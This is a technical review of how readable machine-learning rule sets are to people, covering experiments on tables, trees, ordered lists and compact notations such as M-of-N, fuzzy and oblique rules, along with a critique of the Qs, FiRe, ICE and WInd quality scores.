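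A class can also do well just because its models are long. Computer scientists measure the work relative to the size of the model, so a bulky notation makes a question look easier. The extreme case is a table with one row for every possible combination of feature values. All four questions from Barceló and colleagues are easy for such a table, because a program can search the rows in time polynomial in the table's size, but with 30 yes/no features the table has more than a billion rows. Similarly, the earlier ordered list with ten pairs of conditions belongs to a hard class, while an equivalent tree belongs to an easy one, even though few clerks would choose the tree's 2,047 leaves over the list's 11 entries.

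The approach also covers only some of the notations that extractors use. Barceló et al. and Audemard et al. both restrict their analysis to yes/no features and yes/no outputs, so their results don't rank fuzzy rules or the formulas that CReEPy returned for the stock exchange. Barceló et al. present their work as a comparison between a formal notion of interpretability and common beliefs about a subjective one, and don't claim to have found the right definition.

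The complexity results are more useful to someone who builds software for questioning a model. If the bank's clerks can ask a program why the model refused an applicant, they may never need to read the rules, but it matters whether the program can answer quickly. The clerks will still have to read the answers, and certificate complexity can be used to compare answer lengths between individual rules. Cooper and colleagues note that a tree of depth k guarantees explanations of at most k conditions, but that some rules, like the loan policy, have explanations shorter than the depth of their trees.

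## Do people read the same logic better as a table, a tree or a list?

Complexity theory measures how much work a computer does, so researchers test people to learn how hard rules are for them to read. They usually give people a set of rules and some new cases, and ask what the rules would output. They record how many answers are correct, how long people take and how confident they feel.

Following Muggleton and colleagues (2018), Fürnkranz and colleagues define comprehensibility only by the mistakes people make on new cases drawn at random from a given task. A mistake is an answer that differs from the model's output, even if the model is wrong.

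Because the cases are random, the result depends on how common each kind of case is. Suppose a clerk reads rule 3 of the bank's ordered list on its own and approves everyone with more than 2 years in the job. The clerk will wrongly approve applicants with a steady job, a low income and a high debt, whom rule 2 refuses. If all eight combinations of the three conditions are equally common, the clerk gets one case in eight wrong. If only one applicant in a hundred has the refused combination, the error rate is 1%, although the clerk misunderstands the list just as badly.

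The definition also favours trivial models. Fürnkranz and colleagues note that a model that puts every case in the same class is very easy to apply. A model that refuses everyone would therefore score better under this definition than any version of the loan policy. An experiment that compares shapes has to keep the logic the same. Otherwise, people may do better with one shape only because its rules are simpler.

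When people make few mistakes with either model, the time they take can still reveal a difference. Muggleton and colleagues measured how long people spent inspecting a definition and how long they took to think of a suitable name for it. Piltaver and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible*, timed people on four kinds of decision-tree task: classify, explain, validate and discover. Different tasks may favour different notations. Someone classifying one applicant follows a single path through a tree, but someone looking for every route to a refusal has to check all the leaves.

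Confidence is the weakest of the three measures. The clerk who misreads rule 3 may feel completely sure of the answer.

### Tables against trees

One of the most direct comparisons is *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011), which tested decision tables, binary decision trees, propositional rules and oblique rules on inexperienced users. Participants were most accurate, fastest and most confident with tables, and most also considered them the easiest to use. According to Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) in *Visualizing Rule Sets*, the rules came in seven sizes, and people tended to take longer as the tasks became more complex.

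The oblique rules make this experiment relevant to notation as well as shape. But we can't infer from the tables' better overall results how much a readability score should add for an oblique condition. That amount probably also depends on the condition, since adding two whole numbers is much easier than calculating CReEPy's sum of five indices with weights such as 0.63 and −0.05.

Tables did worst in an older experiment with programmers. Vessey and Weber (1986), in *Structured tools and conditional logic*, compared tables and trees with structured English, which is text laid out as if-then-else statements. They divided a programmer's work into identifying the conditions that lead to each action and turning them into a sequence of program code. Tables came last at both tasks. Trees did better than structured English for identifying conditions, and the two did equally well for writing the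 sequence.

According to Yuan and colleagues, Vessey and Weber found structured text better than both trees and tables for identifying conditions. But Vessey and Weber rank trees first in their own abstract.

The 124 volunteers, students of information systems and computer science, took part in three experiments. In the first, they turned a prose description into a tree, a table or structured English. In the second, they received the logic in one of these forms and wrote a program from it in COBOL, a business programming language. In the third, they did both, turning prose into one of the forms and then writing the program. Vessey and Weber counted errors in using the programming language and in the logic, and timed the work.

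The second experiment is the closest to reading extracted rules because it was the only one that gave people a layout someone else had prepared. It mainly involved writing a sequence, and trees had no advantage over structured English for that part of the work. The participants were still writing a program, not deciding what the rules meant for a particular case.

*A Comparison of the Decision Table and Tree* (Subramanian, Nosek and colleagues, 1992) used a task closer to a clerk's work. According to Yuan and colleagues, participants simulated investment decisions by following either a table or a tree, and trees were better for interpreting the logic. Subramanian and colleagues also argue that such comparisons should account for readers' cognitive style, ability and background. If one group happens to include more people used to working with trees, its average will reflect their experience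 as well as the layout.

Opinion surveys have also favoured trees. In one, users rated decision trees more understandable than rules, and on at least one of two data sets they rated more complex models less understandable. But people may give a model a low rating because it contradicts what they already know, even if they could apply it easily. The survey is therefore weaker evidence of how hard the models are to read than an experiment in which people use them.

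*RuleMatrix* (2018), a paper on visualising rules, found no consensus that trees are the best way to show rule-based models. It also notes that earlier studies had presented rules only as text. Trees are usually drawn as diagrams, so when a tree beats a list of rules, the drawing may explain some of the difference.

### Ordered lists against unordered sets

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2016) compared unordered rule sets with Bayesian rule lists, which are ordered and produced by a statistical learning algorithm. Yuan and colleagues report that people interpreted the unordered rules more accurately and quickly, and were better at describing exactly which cases got which output.

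This is to be expected if ordered lists are hard to read because the reader has to account for the earlier rules. To describe who is refused under the bank's list, a clerk has to combine rule 4 with the condition that none of the three rules above it applies. In the unordered set, the three refusal rules give the complete answer.

Lakkaraju and colleagues compared ordered lists with unordered sets produced by different algorithms, so the two could differ in logic and size as well as shape. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that converting an ordered list into an unordered set makes it easier to read. Conversion can also make a list much longer. The earlier list with four entries became nine unordered rules. People may well find nine independent rules easier than nine dependent ones, but not necessarily easier than four dependent ones.

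A clerk applying an ordered list to one applicant can go down the entries and stop at the first that fits, without working out the full logic of any later entry. Unordered rules may therefore have a smaller advantage for deciding single cases than for describing the whole policy.

### The same rules in four layouts

The experiments so far leave some doubt about whether the shape, the drawing or the rules themselves made the difference. *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (Yuan and colleagues, 2021) removed much of this doubt by showing everyone the same rules in different layouts.

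They recruited 338 people online in the United States and Britain. Each person saw 18 rules about the risk of a disease. The rules used eight features with values such as low, medium and high, and no rule had more than three conditions. There were four layouts, each shown to a separate group:

- ordinary text, with each rule's conditions written one after another;
- aligned text, with a separate column for each feature;
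- aligned graphics, with position and colour showing the values;
- an aligned combination of text and graphics.

The rules came from diabetes data. In a pilot study, participants could guess many answers from what they knew about age or body weight, without paying much attention to the rules. Yuan and colleagues therefore replaced the feature names with those of minerals, such as calcium and magnesium, and told participants that the disease was hypothetical.

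In one task, participants had to find the most common prediction among the rules that matched a partial description, such as a person with high calcium. In the other, they worked backwards from a prediction, for example by finding the most common magnesium value among the rules that predicted high risk. Each task had five scored questions, each with three possible answers.

The bank's decision table shows why columns help with such questions. To find the usual decision for applicants with a debt below 10,000, a reader can look down the debt column for the three rows marked "yes" and see two approvals and one refusal. In ordinary text, the reader has to search every rule for the word "debt", which may be in a different place each time.

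The table compares each aligned layout with ordinary text. It gives the average time saved per question, then the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Layout | Finding the prediction | Finding the feature value |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned text | 18.4 seconds / +3 | 7.4 seconds / 0 |
| Aligned graphics | 19.4 seconds / +2 | 11.5 seconds / −2 |
| Aligned text and graphics | 18.6 seconds / +2 | 9.9 seconds / +1 |

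People took more than 40 seconds to find the prediction with ordinary text and less than 30 seconds with any of the aligned layouts. Replacing the aligned text with graphics saved only about one more second. Finding a feature value with ordinary text also took around 40 seconds on average, and graphics saved about four seconds more than aligned text did.

In the first task of Yuan and colleagues' study, people were slightly more confident with the aligned layouts than with ordinary text, by about 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers had expected the opposite because ordinary text is familiar.

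The ordinary and aligned text contained the same rules, with the same number of conditions and constants. Any measure of their logic, such as DNF length or Boolean complexity, therefore gives both versions the same score and cannot predict the 18-second difference. A score could also include the layout, but then the same extracted rules would get different scores depending on how they were printed.

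These results depend heavily on whether readability is measured by mistakes or by time. Accuracy was close to 100% with every layout in the first task, so the layouts would seem nearly equal if only mistakes counted. Accuracy was this high partly because Yuan and colleagues designed the questions to test speed more than correctness. With harder questions or a strict time limit, the slower layout might also have produced more mistakes.

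Aligned text is very similar to a decision table, so the experiment supports the finding by Huysmans and colleagues that tables are easier to use than rules written as text. But Yuan and colleagues didn't test trees, so their results can't settle whether tables or trees are easier to use. Their questions were also well suited to columns, because people had to compare many rules. A clerk with one complete application may only need to find a rule that fits it, so columns could save less time.

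More recent research doesn't always isolate layout in this way. In *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, which concerns radiotherapy risks for breast-cancer patients, users judged a model's output presented as the original rules, as a radar chart of the factors contributing to the risk, and as a list of those factors with percentages. The chart and the list show calculated weights that the original rules don't contain. So the ratings can show which explanation users find more useful, but not whether they would read the same rules better in a different layout.

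### Task, reader and size

The conflicting results are easier to reconcile if the best format depends on the task. Vessey and Weber's students were writing programs, while the participants in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues were comparing rules. A table is plausibly useful for comparing rules but awkward for writing a program, which has to test the conditions in some order, as a tree already does.

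Readers differ in their knowledge of the subject and their experience with each layout. Yuan and colleagues hid the real feature names so that participants would have to read the rules, but the bank's clerks will know what income and debt are. They may answer familiar cases correctly without reading carefully, then make mistakes where the policy contradicts their expectations. Invented names are better for isolating the effect of layout, but an experiment with real names would better predict how clerks will perform at work.

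Size can also change the ranking. The policy "yes if a and b, otherwise no" takes two entries as an ordered list and three leaves as a tree, so readers may find the two about equally easy to read. In the earlier example with ten alternative pairs, the list has 11 entries and the tree has 2,047 leaves. An experiment with small trees can't show how well people would read one that large.

Tables have a similar problem when there are many features. The 18 rules in Yuan and colleagues' experiment needed a grid of 144 cells, of which at most 54 contained a condition. With 80 features instead of eight, the grid would have had 1,440 cells but still no more than 54 conditions. Columns might then slow readers down, because almost all of the grid would be blank. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary text is more compact, but they tested only one size of rule set.

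An experiment can support a claim such as "people like these answered these questions faster with a table of this size", but not a general ranking of tables, trees and lists. Such a ranking wouldn't settle the choice between notations either. Suppose tests showed that a bank's clerks decide applications faster with a tree, while its auditors find errors in the policy faster with a table. Giving each layout a single score would then misrepresent the results for at least one group.

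## Are compact notations easier for people than long plain rules?

Sabbatini and Calegari argue that M-of-N, fuzzy and oblique rules are harder to read than plain ones, but they report no tests with readers.

They note that readers of fuzzy rules have to interpret labels and calculate degrees. Their example for oblique rules is sorting objects by weight, volume and position. People can easily consider these features one at a time, but not a weighted sum of weight and position. This example is unusually hard because a weight added to a position has no obvious meaning. The bank's "income − debt" is probably easier to think about because it is an amount of money.

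Their main concern about M-of-N rules is that a large N hides how much each feature affects the outcome. If all combinations of conditions are equally common, each condition in a 2-of-3 rule changes the decision in half of all cases, namely when exactly one of the other two holds. In a 4-of-9 rule, each condition changes the decision only when exactly three of the other eight hold, which happens in 56 of 256 combinations, or 22%. But each condition has the same small effect in the plain version of the rule, because the logic is the same, so a policy like this may be hard to grasp in any notation.

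Whether a compact rule is easier for people also depends on what it is compared with. A 4-of-9 rule is probably harder to apply than a plain rule with four conditions, but the two express different policies. The equivalent plain rule, written in DNF, has 504 conditions, and few people would prefer to read it.

### What slows readers down

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured which kinds of complexity in plain rules slow readers the most. They invented aliens with particular tastes in food or reactions to medicines, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Each question was about a different alien and came with a set of rules, such as one that recommends certain foods if the alien is calm and the weather is sunny.

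In three tasks, participants chose a recommendation that followed from the rules, checked whether a given recommendation was consistent with them, and decided whether changing one fact would change the answer. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367, after excluding those who failed the practice questions and a few who took more than five minutes on one question.

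The table shows how many seconds each change added to the average correct answer, according to the researchers' statistical model.

| Change | Range tested | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 2 to 10 lines | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each output | 2 or 5 terms | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 1 to 5 concepts | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | Yes or no | 13.0 | 7.9 |
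| One more repetition of a condition | 2 to 5 occurrences | 1.9 | 0.9 |

New concepts had the largest effect for each item added. Going from one new concept to five added more than 20 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added about 10. Both effects of new concepts were statistically significant for medicines and recipes, but the effect of repetition was significant for neither. The paper is inconsistent about length. Its text reports a significant effect only for recipes, but its results table gives much stronger evidence for medicines.

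None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, but complexity may still make rules harder to use. Everyone in the analysis had already passed the practice questions, and Lage and colleagues think their instructions led people to slow down instead of making mistakes.

Lage and colleagues' most relevant result for compact notation is that people answered faster when rules wrote out their conditions than when they used named concepts. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), which describes a similar experiment, gives an example in which "windy" means that the alien is checking the news or coughing. Later rules can then use "windy" instead of both conditions, which makes them shorter. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan.

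A fuzzy label such as "high income" is also defined elsewhere, so it could slow readers down for the same reason. But the aliens' concepts were arbitrary and changed from question to question, whereas a bank clerk could learn what "high income" means once and use it for years. Lage and colleagues cite an earlier study by Schmid and others in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes helped people apply rules faster. Neither experiment tested labels that apply by degree, as fuzzy labels do.

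The line counts also give a rough estimate of reading time for M-of-N rules. Writing the 2-of-3 loan rule as a DNF takes three lines instead of one. At about one second per line, the extra lines would add two seconds, so the compact version would be faster only if "at least 2 of" added less than two seconds. A 4-of-9 rule would need 125 extra lines, which would add more than two minutes. Lage and colleagues tested only up to ten lines, and readers might search a much longer list differently. Still, the estimate suggests that the plain version might be faster for small M-of-N rules but almost certainly not for large ones.

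### Convincing rules and usable rules

The crowdsourcing study by Fürnkranz and colleagues examined how plausible people find rules, not how easily they can use them. In one of their examples, a short rule calls a mushroom edible if it smells of anise. A longer rule with the same conclusion requires broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. The longer rule takes four checks instead of one, but a reader may find it more convincing because it seems to rest on more evidence.

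In the first experiment, the researchers collected 1,002 judgements on 158 pairs of rules. The two rules in most pairs covered similar numbers of cases and were about equally accurate, so that differences in quality wouldn't explain people's choices. They then calculated the rank correlation between a rule's extra length and people's preference for it. A positive value means people tended to prefer the longer rule.

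| Subject of the rules | Correlation with length |
|---|---|
| Poisonous and edible mushrooms | 0.37 |
| Quality of life in cities | 0.20 |
| Traffic accidents by country | 0.05 |
| Film ratings | −0.01 |

Only the first two correlations were statistically significant. One possible explanation was that people misread "and". A loan offer for "nurses and teachers" is open to anyone in either profession, but in a logical rule, "and" requires both conditions to hold.

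A second experiment therefore added test questions about rules whose conditions couldn't all be true at once. Among people who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (correlation −0.03) and weakened for mushrooms (0.28). The share of people who failed the initial quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. This suggests that many people misunderstand conjunction, the most basic operator in plain rules, so researchers comparing plain rules with M-of-N rules shouldn't assume that a conjunction is always easy to read.

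Expert opinion on weighted notations is also divided. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Igor Kononenko in which medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. They preferred explanations that listed a weight for every feature, grouped by whether it supported or opposed the conclusion. But Lage and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Hayete and Bienkowska that found a preference for trees without oblique conditions. A preference for weights doesn't show that they are easy to use, because a doctor may want to see all the evidence about a patient even if adding up the weights is tedious.

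### One financial model in four forms

Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, compared notations by showing people four versions of the same financial models. The models were equations trained directly on data about loan defaults and online fraud, not rules extracted from a black box.

Each equation multiplies features raised to different powers. One of the paper's examples estimates the risk that a customer will default on a credit card:

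risk score = constant × utilisation^1.4 × months employed^−0.9 × age^−0.4

Utilisation is the share of the credit limit in use. The model first rescales all three features to a common range of positive numbers. Doubling the rescaled utilisation multiplies the score by about 2.6, and doubling the months employed divides it by about 1.9.

The researchers simplified their equations in several steps. They first removed the features with the smallest powers, which left a shorter equation. They then made three other versions from the features that remained:

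- A directional rule replaces every power with 1 or −1. It keeps the direction of each effect but not its strength, so doubling the utilisation or halving the months employed would each double the score.
- A scorecard turns each feature into a yes/no condition and assigns points according to its power. Here, high utilisation gets 5 points, short employment 3 and low age 1, and the card flags anyone with at least 6 points.
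- A tally counts how many of these conditions hold, which makes it an M-of-N rule. The example flags anyone who meets at least two of the three.

A young customer who has been employed for a short time but has low utilisation gets 4 points, so the scorecard doesn't flag her, but the tally does because she meets two conditions. The versions simplify the same equation, but they are not equivalent rules.

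Participants saw the shorter equation and the three simpler versions for the loan model and the fraud model. They rated how easy each version was to understand and chose the one they preferred to use in practice. They received no information about predictive performance. Thirty-six people responded. The analysis by profession included 34 of them: 14 with a background in finance or risk, three of whom also did AI research, and 20 other AI researchers.

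For every version, participants correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction in 92% to 100% of answers. They also rated all three simpler versions easier to understand than the equation, for both models. But the two groups preferred different versions, as the table shows. The results combine the loan and fraud models.

| Group | Equation | Directional rule | Scorecard or tally |
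|---|---|---|---|
| Finance or risk | 14% | 57% | 29% |
| AI research | 10% | 18% | 72% |

These percentages come from few choices. Assuming each participant chose once per model, the finance group preferred the directional rule in 16 of 28 choices, and the AI researchers preferred a scorecard or tally in 29 of 40. The last column combines two versions, so it doesn't show how many people preferred the M-of-N rule. People choosing at random would pick one of these two versions half the time.

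The high scores for understanding are also weak evidence of how well people could apply the rules. Someone who knows that a low total payment increases the predicted risk may still be unable to decide whether to flag a particular loan. The printed directional rule for loans predicts default when seven features are "high" or "low", joined by commas and "and". The classifier multiplies and divides the actual values, then compares the result with a threshold that the text doesn't give, but a reader would naturally think that all seven conditions have to hold. The scorecard and tally for loans give thresholds for the total but not for what counts as "high" on each feature.

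The two point-based versions also behave very differently. The loan scorecard gives the seven conditions 5, 5, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 points and requires at least 11, while the tally requires at least six of the seven conditions. The scorecard therefore flags 39 of the 128 possible combinations of conditions, while the tally flags only 8. For fraud, the tally requires all four conditions, so it is an ordinary conjunction and doesn't test how well people understand counting.

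Lumadjeng and colleagues also measured how much predictive performance and fidelity each simplification loses. They mainly measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows how well a model finds rare cases without raising many false alarms. A perfect model scores 1, while random guessing scores about 0.10 for loans and 0.09 for fraud. Fidelity is how closely a simplified version reproduces the full equation's ranking of cases by risk. It is 1 for an identical ranking and about 0 for an unrelated one.

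| Version | Loans: performance | Loans: fidelity | Fraud: performance | Fraud: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equation | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Shorter equation | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Directional rule | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Scorecard | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Tally | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.66 |

Shortening the loan equation from 42 features to about six barely reduced performance, but turning the remaining features into yes/no conditions reduced it greatly. Part of this loss occurred because the researchers usually split "high" from "low" at the median instead of searching for the best threshold. A model designed as a scorecard from the start could perform better. The directional rule's results come from the underlying calculation, and someone who applied the printed sentence literally would make different predictions.

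The study is good evidence that people find simplified rules easier to understand than an equation full of powers. It is weaker evidence on whether M-of-N notation is harder than plain rules, because no participant saw an M-of-N rule written out in DNF. For the loan model, the DNF version would have needed seven conjunctions of six conditions each.

### Learning weighted sums from examples

Psychologists have studied weighted sums for decades, mostly by testing how people learn categories from examples. A category is linearly separable if every case can be classified correctly by comparing a weighted sum of its features with a threshold. The 2-of-3 loan policy is linearly separable, as the points system with 2, 3 and 4 points showed. The rule "a and b are both true or both false" is not linearly separable, because no weights classify all four combinations correctly.

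If people naturally thought in weighted sums, they should find linearly separable categories easier to learn than other categories. Medin and Schwanenflugel (1981), in *Linear separability in classification learning*, tested this in four experiments and found no evidence that linear separability strongly affects how well people classify. The best-known experiment matched the separable and non-separable category pairs on how similar members were within each category and between the two categories in a pair.

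*Linear separability and human category learning* describes a replication of that experiment, which had a small sample and an unusual method. The replication also found no advantage for linearly separable categories. According to *Multitask learning over shared subspaces*, Levering, Conaway and Kurtz (2019) found in *Revisiting the linear separability constraint* that categories without linear separability were easier to learn. These results fit the earlier finding that people learn "both true or both false" more easily than the 2-of-3 rule.

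There is also evidence on the other side. In *Multitask learning over shared subspaces*, people averaged 73.5% accuracy on linear tasks and 58.9% on nonlinear ones, but they always did the linear tasks second, so practice may explain the difference. *Straight talk about linear separability* criticizes most earlier studies for using small categories with little to tell them apart. The experiments with three yes/no features, for instance, had only eight possible objects, and participants saw six of them during learning. People may not need a rule to memorize so few objects.

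Another line of research, associated with the psychologists Gregory Ashby and Todd Maddox, compares categories that correspond more closely to plain and oblique rules. *Categorization* describes a typical pair of tasks in which each object has two features, X and Y. In one task, the category depends only on whether X is above or below 50. In the other, the boundary is diagonal, so people have to use both features. The objects in the second task are those from the first rotated by 45 degrees, which keeps the categories equally far apart.

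One theory holds that people learn these two kinds of category with different mental systems. *The Effect of Concurrent Auditory Working Memory Task in Auditory Category Learning* describes the first as testing rules that people can put into words, such as "frequencies below 300 belong to category A", and the second as procedural, learning through practice. This might seem to support the view that oblique rules are hard to read, since people don't find the diagonal boundary by putting a rule into words.

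However, one experiment shows that a rule can be hard to find but easy to read. In *Social incentives improve deliberative but not procedural learning in older adults*, participants sorted objects with four features, one of which was irrelevant. The other three, X, Y and Z, each had a value of 1 or −1, and an object belonged to category A if X + Y + Z was greater than 0. The researchers used this as a procedural learning task. But the sum is positive exactly when at least two of the three values are 1, so the category can be written in one short line as a 2-of-3 rule. Participants had up to 150 trials to learn the category from feedback, while someone given the written rule could read it in a few seconds.

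Conversely, someone may learn to sort objects along a diagonal by eye, without knowing any weights, but struggle with the arithmetic when given the same boundary as a formula. Experiments on learning therefore can't measure how much harder an oblique rule is to read than a plain one.

A written rule doesn't remove the effect of examples either. Brooks and Hannah (2006), in *Instantiated Features and the Use of "Rules"*, taught people categories whose members resemble each other without all sharing the same features. In five experiments, familiar-looking features influenced people's later decisions more than new-looking features that fitted the rule equally well, even when people received the rule at the start. A bank clerk might likewise give too much weight to a familiar sign of a steady job, although the written rule counts all three conditions equally. The rules in these experiments were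 deliberately loose, so a precise threshold might reduce the effect.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments gave the same readers the same function in every notation. Huysmans and colleagues came closest to this for plain and oblique rules, while Lumadjeng and colleagues changed the predictions along with the notation.

The missing experiment is simple to set up for M-of-N rules because they have exact plain versions. Readers could decide the same kinds of cases using the 2-of-3 line, its DNF and the points system. Testing larger rules, such as 3-of-5 with its ten conjunctions, would show at what size the compact version becomes faster. The layout would have to stay the same, since Yuan and colleagues found that aligning conditions in columns saved many seconds without changing the rules. The order of the notations would also need to vary between readers, with new feature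 names each time, so that practice with one version didn't help with the next.

Oblique rules can also have exact plain versions if the features take only a few whole-number values. For example, if x and y each run from 0 to 4, "x + y is at most 4" needs five plain rules: x is 0; x is at most 1 and y at most 3; both are at most 2; x is at most 3 and y at most 1; or y is 0. A test could ask readers to classify the same 25 cases using either version. Repeating it with a weight of 0.63 instead of 1 would help separate the difficulty of the notation from the difficulty of the arithmetic.

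Fuzzy rules are harder to include because their answers have degrees. Readers could calculate a credit limit from the earlier pair of fuzzy rules or from the three formulas that give the same limits. They could also judge which of two applicants should get the higher limit.

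## Do the proposed scores solve the problem?

Since their 2022 discussion paper, Sabbatini and Calegari have proposed four scores that each sum up the quality of a rule set in one number. All four measure readability by the number of rules, so a rule containing a weighted sum of five market indices counts the same as a rule containing a single comparison. Other researchers base their scores on what readers prefer or how well they answer questions. These scores come closer to measuring reading effort, but the ones fitted to people's answers cover only mathematical formulas.

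### Four scores built on one count

The oldest score is Qs, which Sabbatini and Calegari, in *Symbolic Knowledge-Extraction Evaluation Metrics* (2023), describe as a product of three losses:

Qs = p × (2 − c) × r

Here p is the predictive loss, such as the share of wrong answers, c is completeness and r is the number of rules. Lower scores are better. The formula uses 2 − c instead of 1 − c because 1 − c would be 0 for a complete rule set, making the whole product 0 however many mistakes the rules made.

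The same paper introduces FiRe, short for "fidelity vs. readability". It drops completeness and adds a parameter, ψ, that the user sets:

FiRe = p × ⌈r/ψ⌉ × r^0.05

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With ψ at 3, for example, six rules count as two. The last factor is small and only separates rule sets that would otherwise tie after rounding. Lower scores are again better.

Sabbatini and Calegari (2025), in *ICE*, bring completeness back and use two S-shaped curves, so that good rule sets score close to 1:

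ICE = 1/(1 + e^(5(φ(1 − a) − 1))) × 1/(1 + e^(0.3ρr − 5)) × c

In this formula, a is predictive performance, such as accuracy, and the user sets φ and ρ to weight performance and readability.

The newest score comes from Sabbatini and Calegari, in *Symbolic Knowledge Quality Evaluation with WInd* (2025). It also runs up to 1, and it has a third weight, ξ, for completeness:

WInd = e^(−3φp²) × e^(−0.01ρr²) × e^(−8ξ(1 − c)²)

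The table shows only the readability part of each score, with all weights and ψ set to 1.

| Rules | Qs (lower is better) | FiRe (lower is better) | ICE (higher is better) | WInd (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.1 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 6 | 6.6 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 10 | 11.2 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 20 | 23.2 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

When the number of rules rises from two to six, Qs triples, FiRe slightly more than triples, WInd falls by 27% and ICE falls by less than 3%. The difference between WInd and ICE comes from how their formulas were built, not from anything about readers. Sabbatini and Calegari chose WInd's constants by considering the formula's mathematical behaviour and the likely range of each input, then checked them with simulations. For ICE, they looked for curves with suitable properties and used curve-fitting tools.

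The choice of curve can decide which extractor ranks first. On a wine data set, the extractor CREAM returned a tree with four leaves and an F1 score of 0.95 (F1 measures accuracy, accounting for both missed cases and false alarms). CART returned a tree with three leaves and an F1 score of 0.89. CREAM has much better Qs and FiRe scores, but CART is slightly ahead on ICE with equal weights, at 0.972 to 0.970. WInd's formula would also put CART first, at 0.88 to 0.85.

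### Odd results from multiplying losses

Qs and FiRe multiply p by their other terms, so a rule set that makes no mistakes (p = 0) gets 0, the best possible score, even if it has 10,000 rules. Sabbatini and Calegari mention this for FiRe but consider a loss of zero practically impossible. However, p can be 0 if it measures disagreement with the black box, because Lal and Mithal's NN2Rules produces rule lists with exactly the same predictions as the network. ICE and WInd avoid the problem because their readability terms still fall as rules are added.

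Leaving out completeness can also make a score favor rules that cover fewer of the possible inputs. On the Iris data set of flower measurements, one version of the extractor GridEx returned six rules that were 98% accurate but covered only 43% of the range of possible inputs. Its FiRe score with ψ at 1 was 0.13. CART's three rules covered the whole range with 95% accuracy but got a worse score, 0.16.

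FiRe's rounding makes the score drop unevenly as rules are removed. With ψ at 3, going from four rules to three cuts the score by about half, while going from three to two cuts it by only 2%. A reader would be unlikely to notice so large a difference between four rules and three. The choice of ψ can also reverse a ranking. In one of the paper's examples, a single rule with an average error of 1.5 ranks above four rules with an average error of 1.0 when ψ is 2, but below them when ψ is 6.

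ICE gives users more control than FiRe. Suppose one rule set has four rules and is 95% accurate, while another has one rule and is 75% accurate. No value of ψ makes the single rule win under FiRe. Under ICE, the single rule wins if the user sets the weight for performance to 0.5 and the weight for readability to 2, and the four rules win if the user swaps the weights. This is useful to someone who knows how much accuracy they would give up for a shorter list. But the weight for readability applies to the number of rules, so users can't use it to account for one of the rules being hard to read.

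In the stock-exchange example, CReEPy's two rules have a higher R² than CART's six, and both sets are complete. CReEPy is therefore ahead or level on every quantity that the four scores use, so no choice of weights that takes those quantities into account can rank CART first. A trader who would rather read six plain rules than one formula with five decimal weights cannot express that preference in the score.

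Sabbatini and Calegari acknowledge this limitation. The FiRe paper leaves the readability of single rules to future work. The ICE paper says there is no established way to compare a tree leaf containing an M-of-N rule with a table row containing a fuzzy rule. The WInd paper says "there are no available techniques to quantitatively and formally assess item readability", where an item is a single rule, and adds that many simple rules may be easier to interpret than a few complex ones.

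The four scores give every rule set a number, whatever its notation, but they do so by ignoring the notation. They therefore meet the demand for a single scale only in a formal sense.

### Merging two rules changes the winner

A published example can test whether the scores reward rewriting. Sabbatini and Calegari compared eight rule sets extracted from two black boxes that classify breast tumours as benign or malignant. With equal weights, the best WInd score was 0.92. It went to a version of GridEx that returned two rules, gave an answer for 94% of the test cases and had an accuracy of 92%. CART was second with a score of 0.90. Its accuracy was also 92%, and its three rules covered every case:

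1. If the worst radius is at most 16.30, benign.
2. If the worst radius is at most 16.79, benign.
3. Otherwise, malignant.

The first rule is unnecessary because every tumour it covers also meets the condition of the second. Removing it leaves a list of two rules that makes the same predictions. Redundant rules like this one can arise because a tree-growing algorithm may split a group when the share of malignant cases differs between the two halves, even if most cases in both are benign.

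The next table compares the scores before and after this change. The middle column was calculated for this report and isn't in the paper. It uses an error rate of 7.7% for CART, inferred from the published Qs score.

| Score | CART, three rules | CART, two rules | GridEx, two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| WInd, equal weights (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Qs (lower is better) | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
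| FiRe, ψ = 0.5 (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| FiRe, ψ = 1 (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| FiRe, ψ = 3 (lower is better) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

CART overtakes GridEx on WInd, on Qs and on FiRe with ψ at 0.5 or 1. The FiRe results are close. The extractors would tie at both settings if both had exactly the rounded accuracy of 92%, but the published scores imply that CART's error rate is slightly below 8% and GridEx's slightly above. CART was already ahead on FiRe with ψ at 3. It would also have been ahead on ICE, at about 0.97 to 0.92, because ICE multiplies directly by completeness and so penalises GridEx more for the cases it leaves unanswered.

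Two published scores in the same table don't match their formulas. A version of CART with six leaves has a FiRe score of 0.19, which appears to be a misprint for about 1.2. A version with three leaves has a WInd score of 0.97, but the formula gives about 0.87. As printed, each would be the best score at its setting, but the paper's text gives a different winner in both cases.

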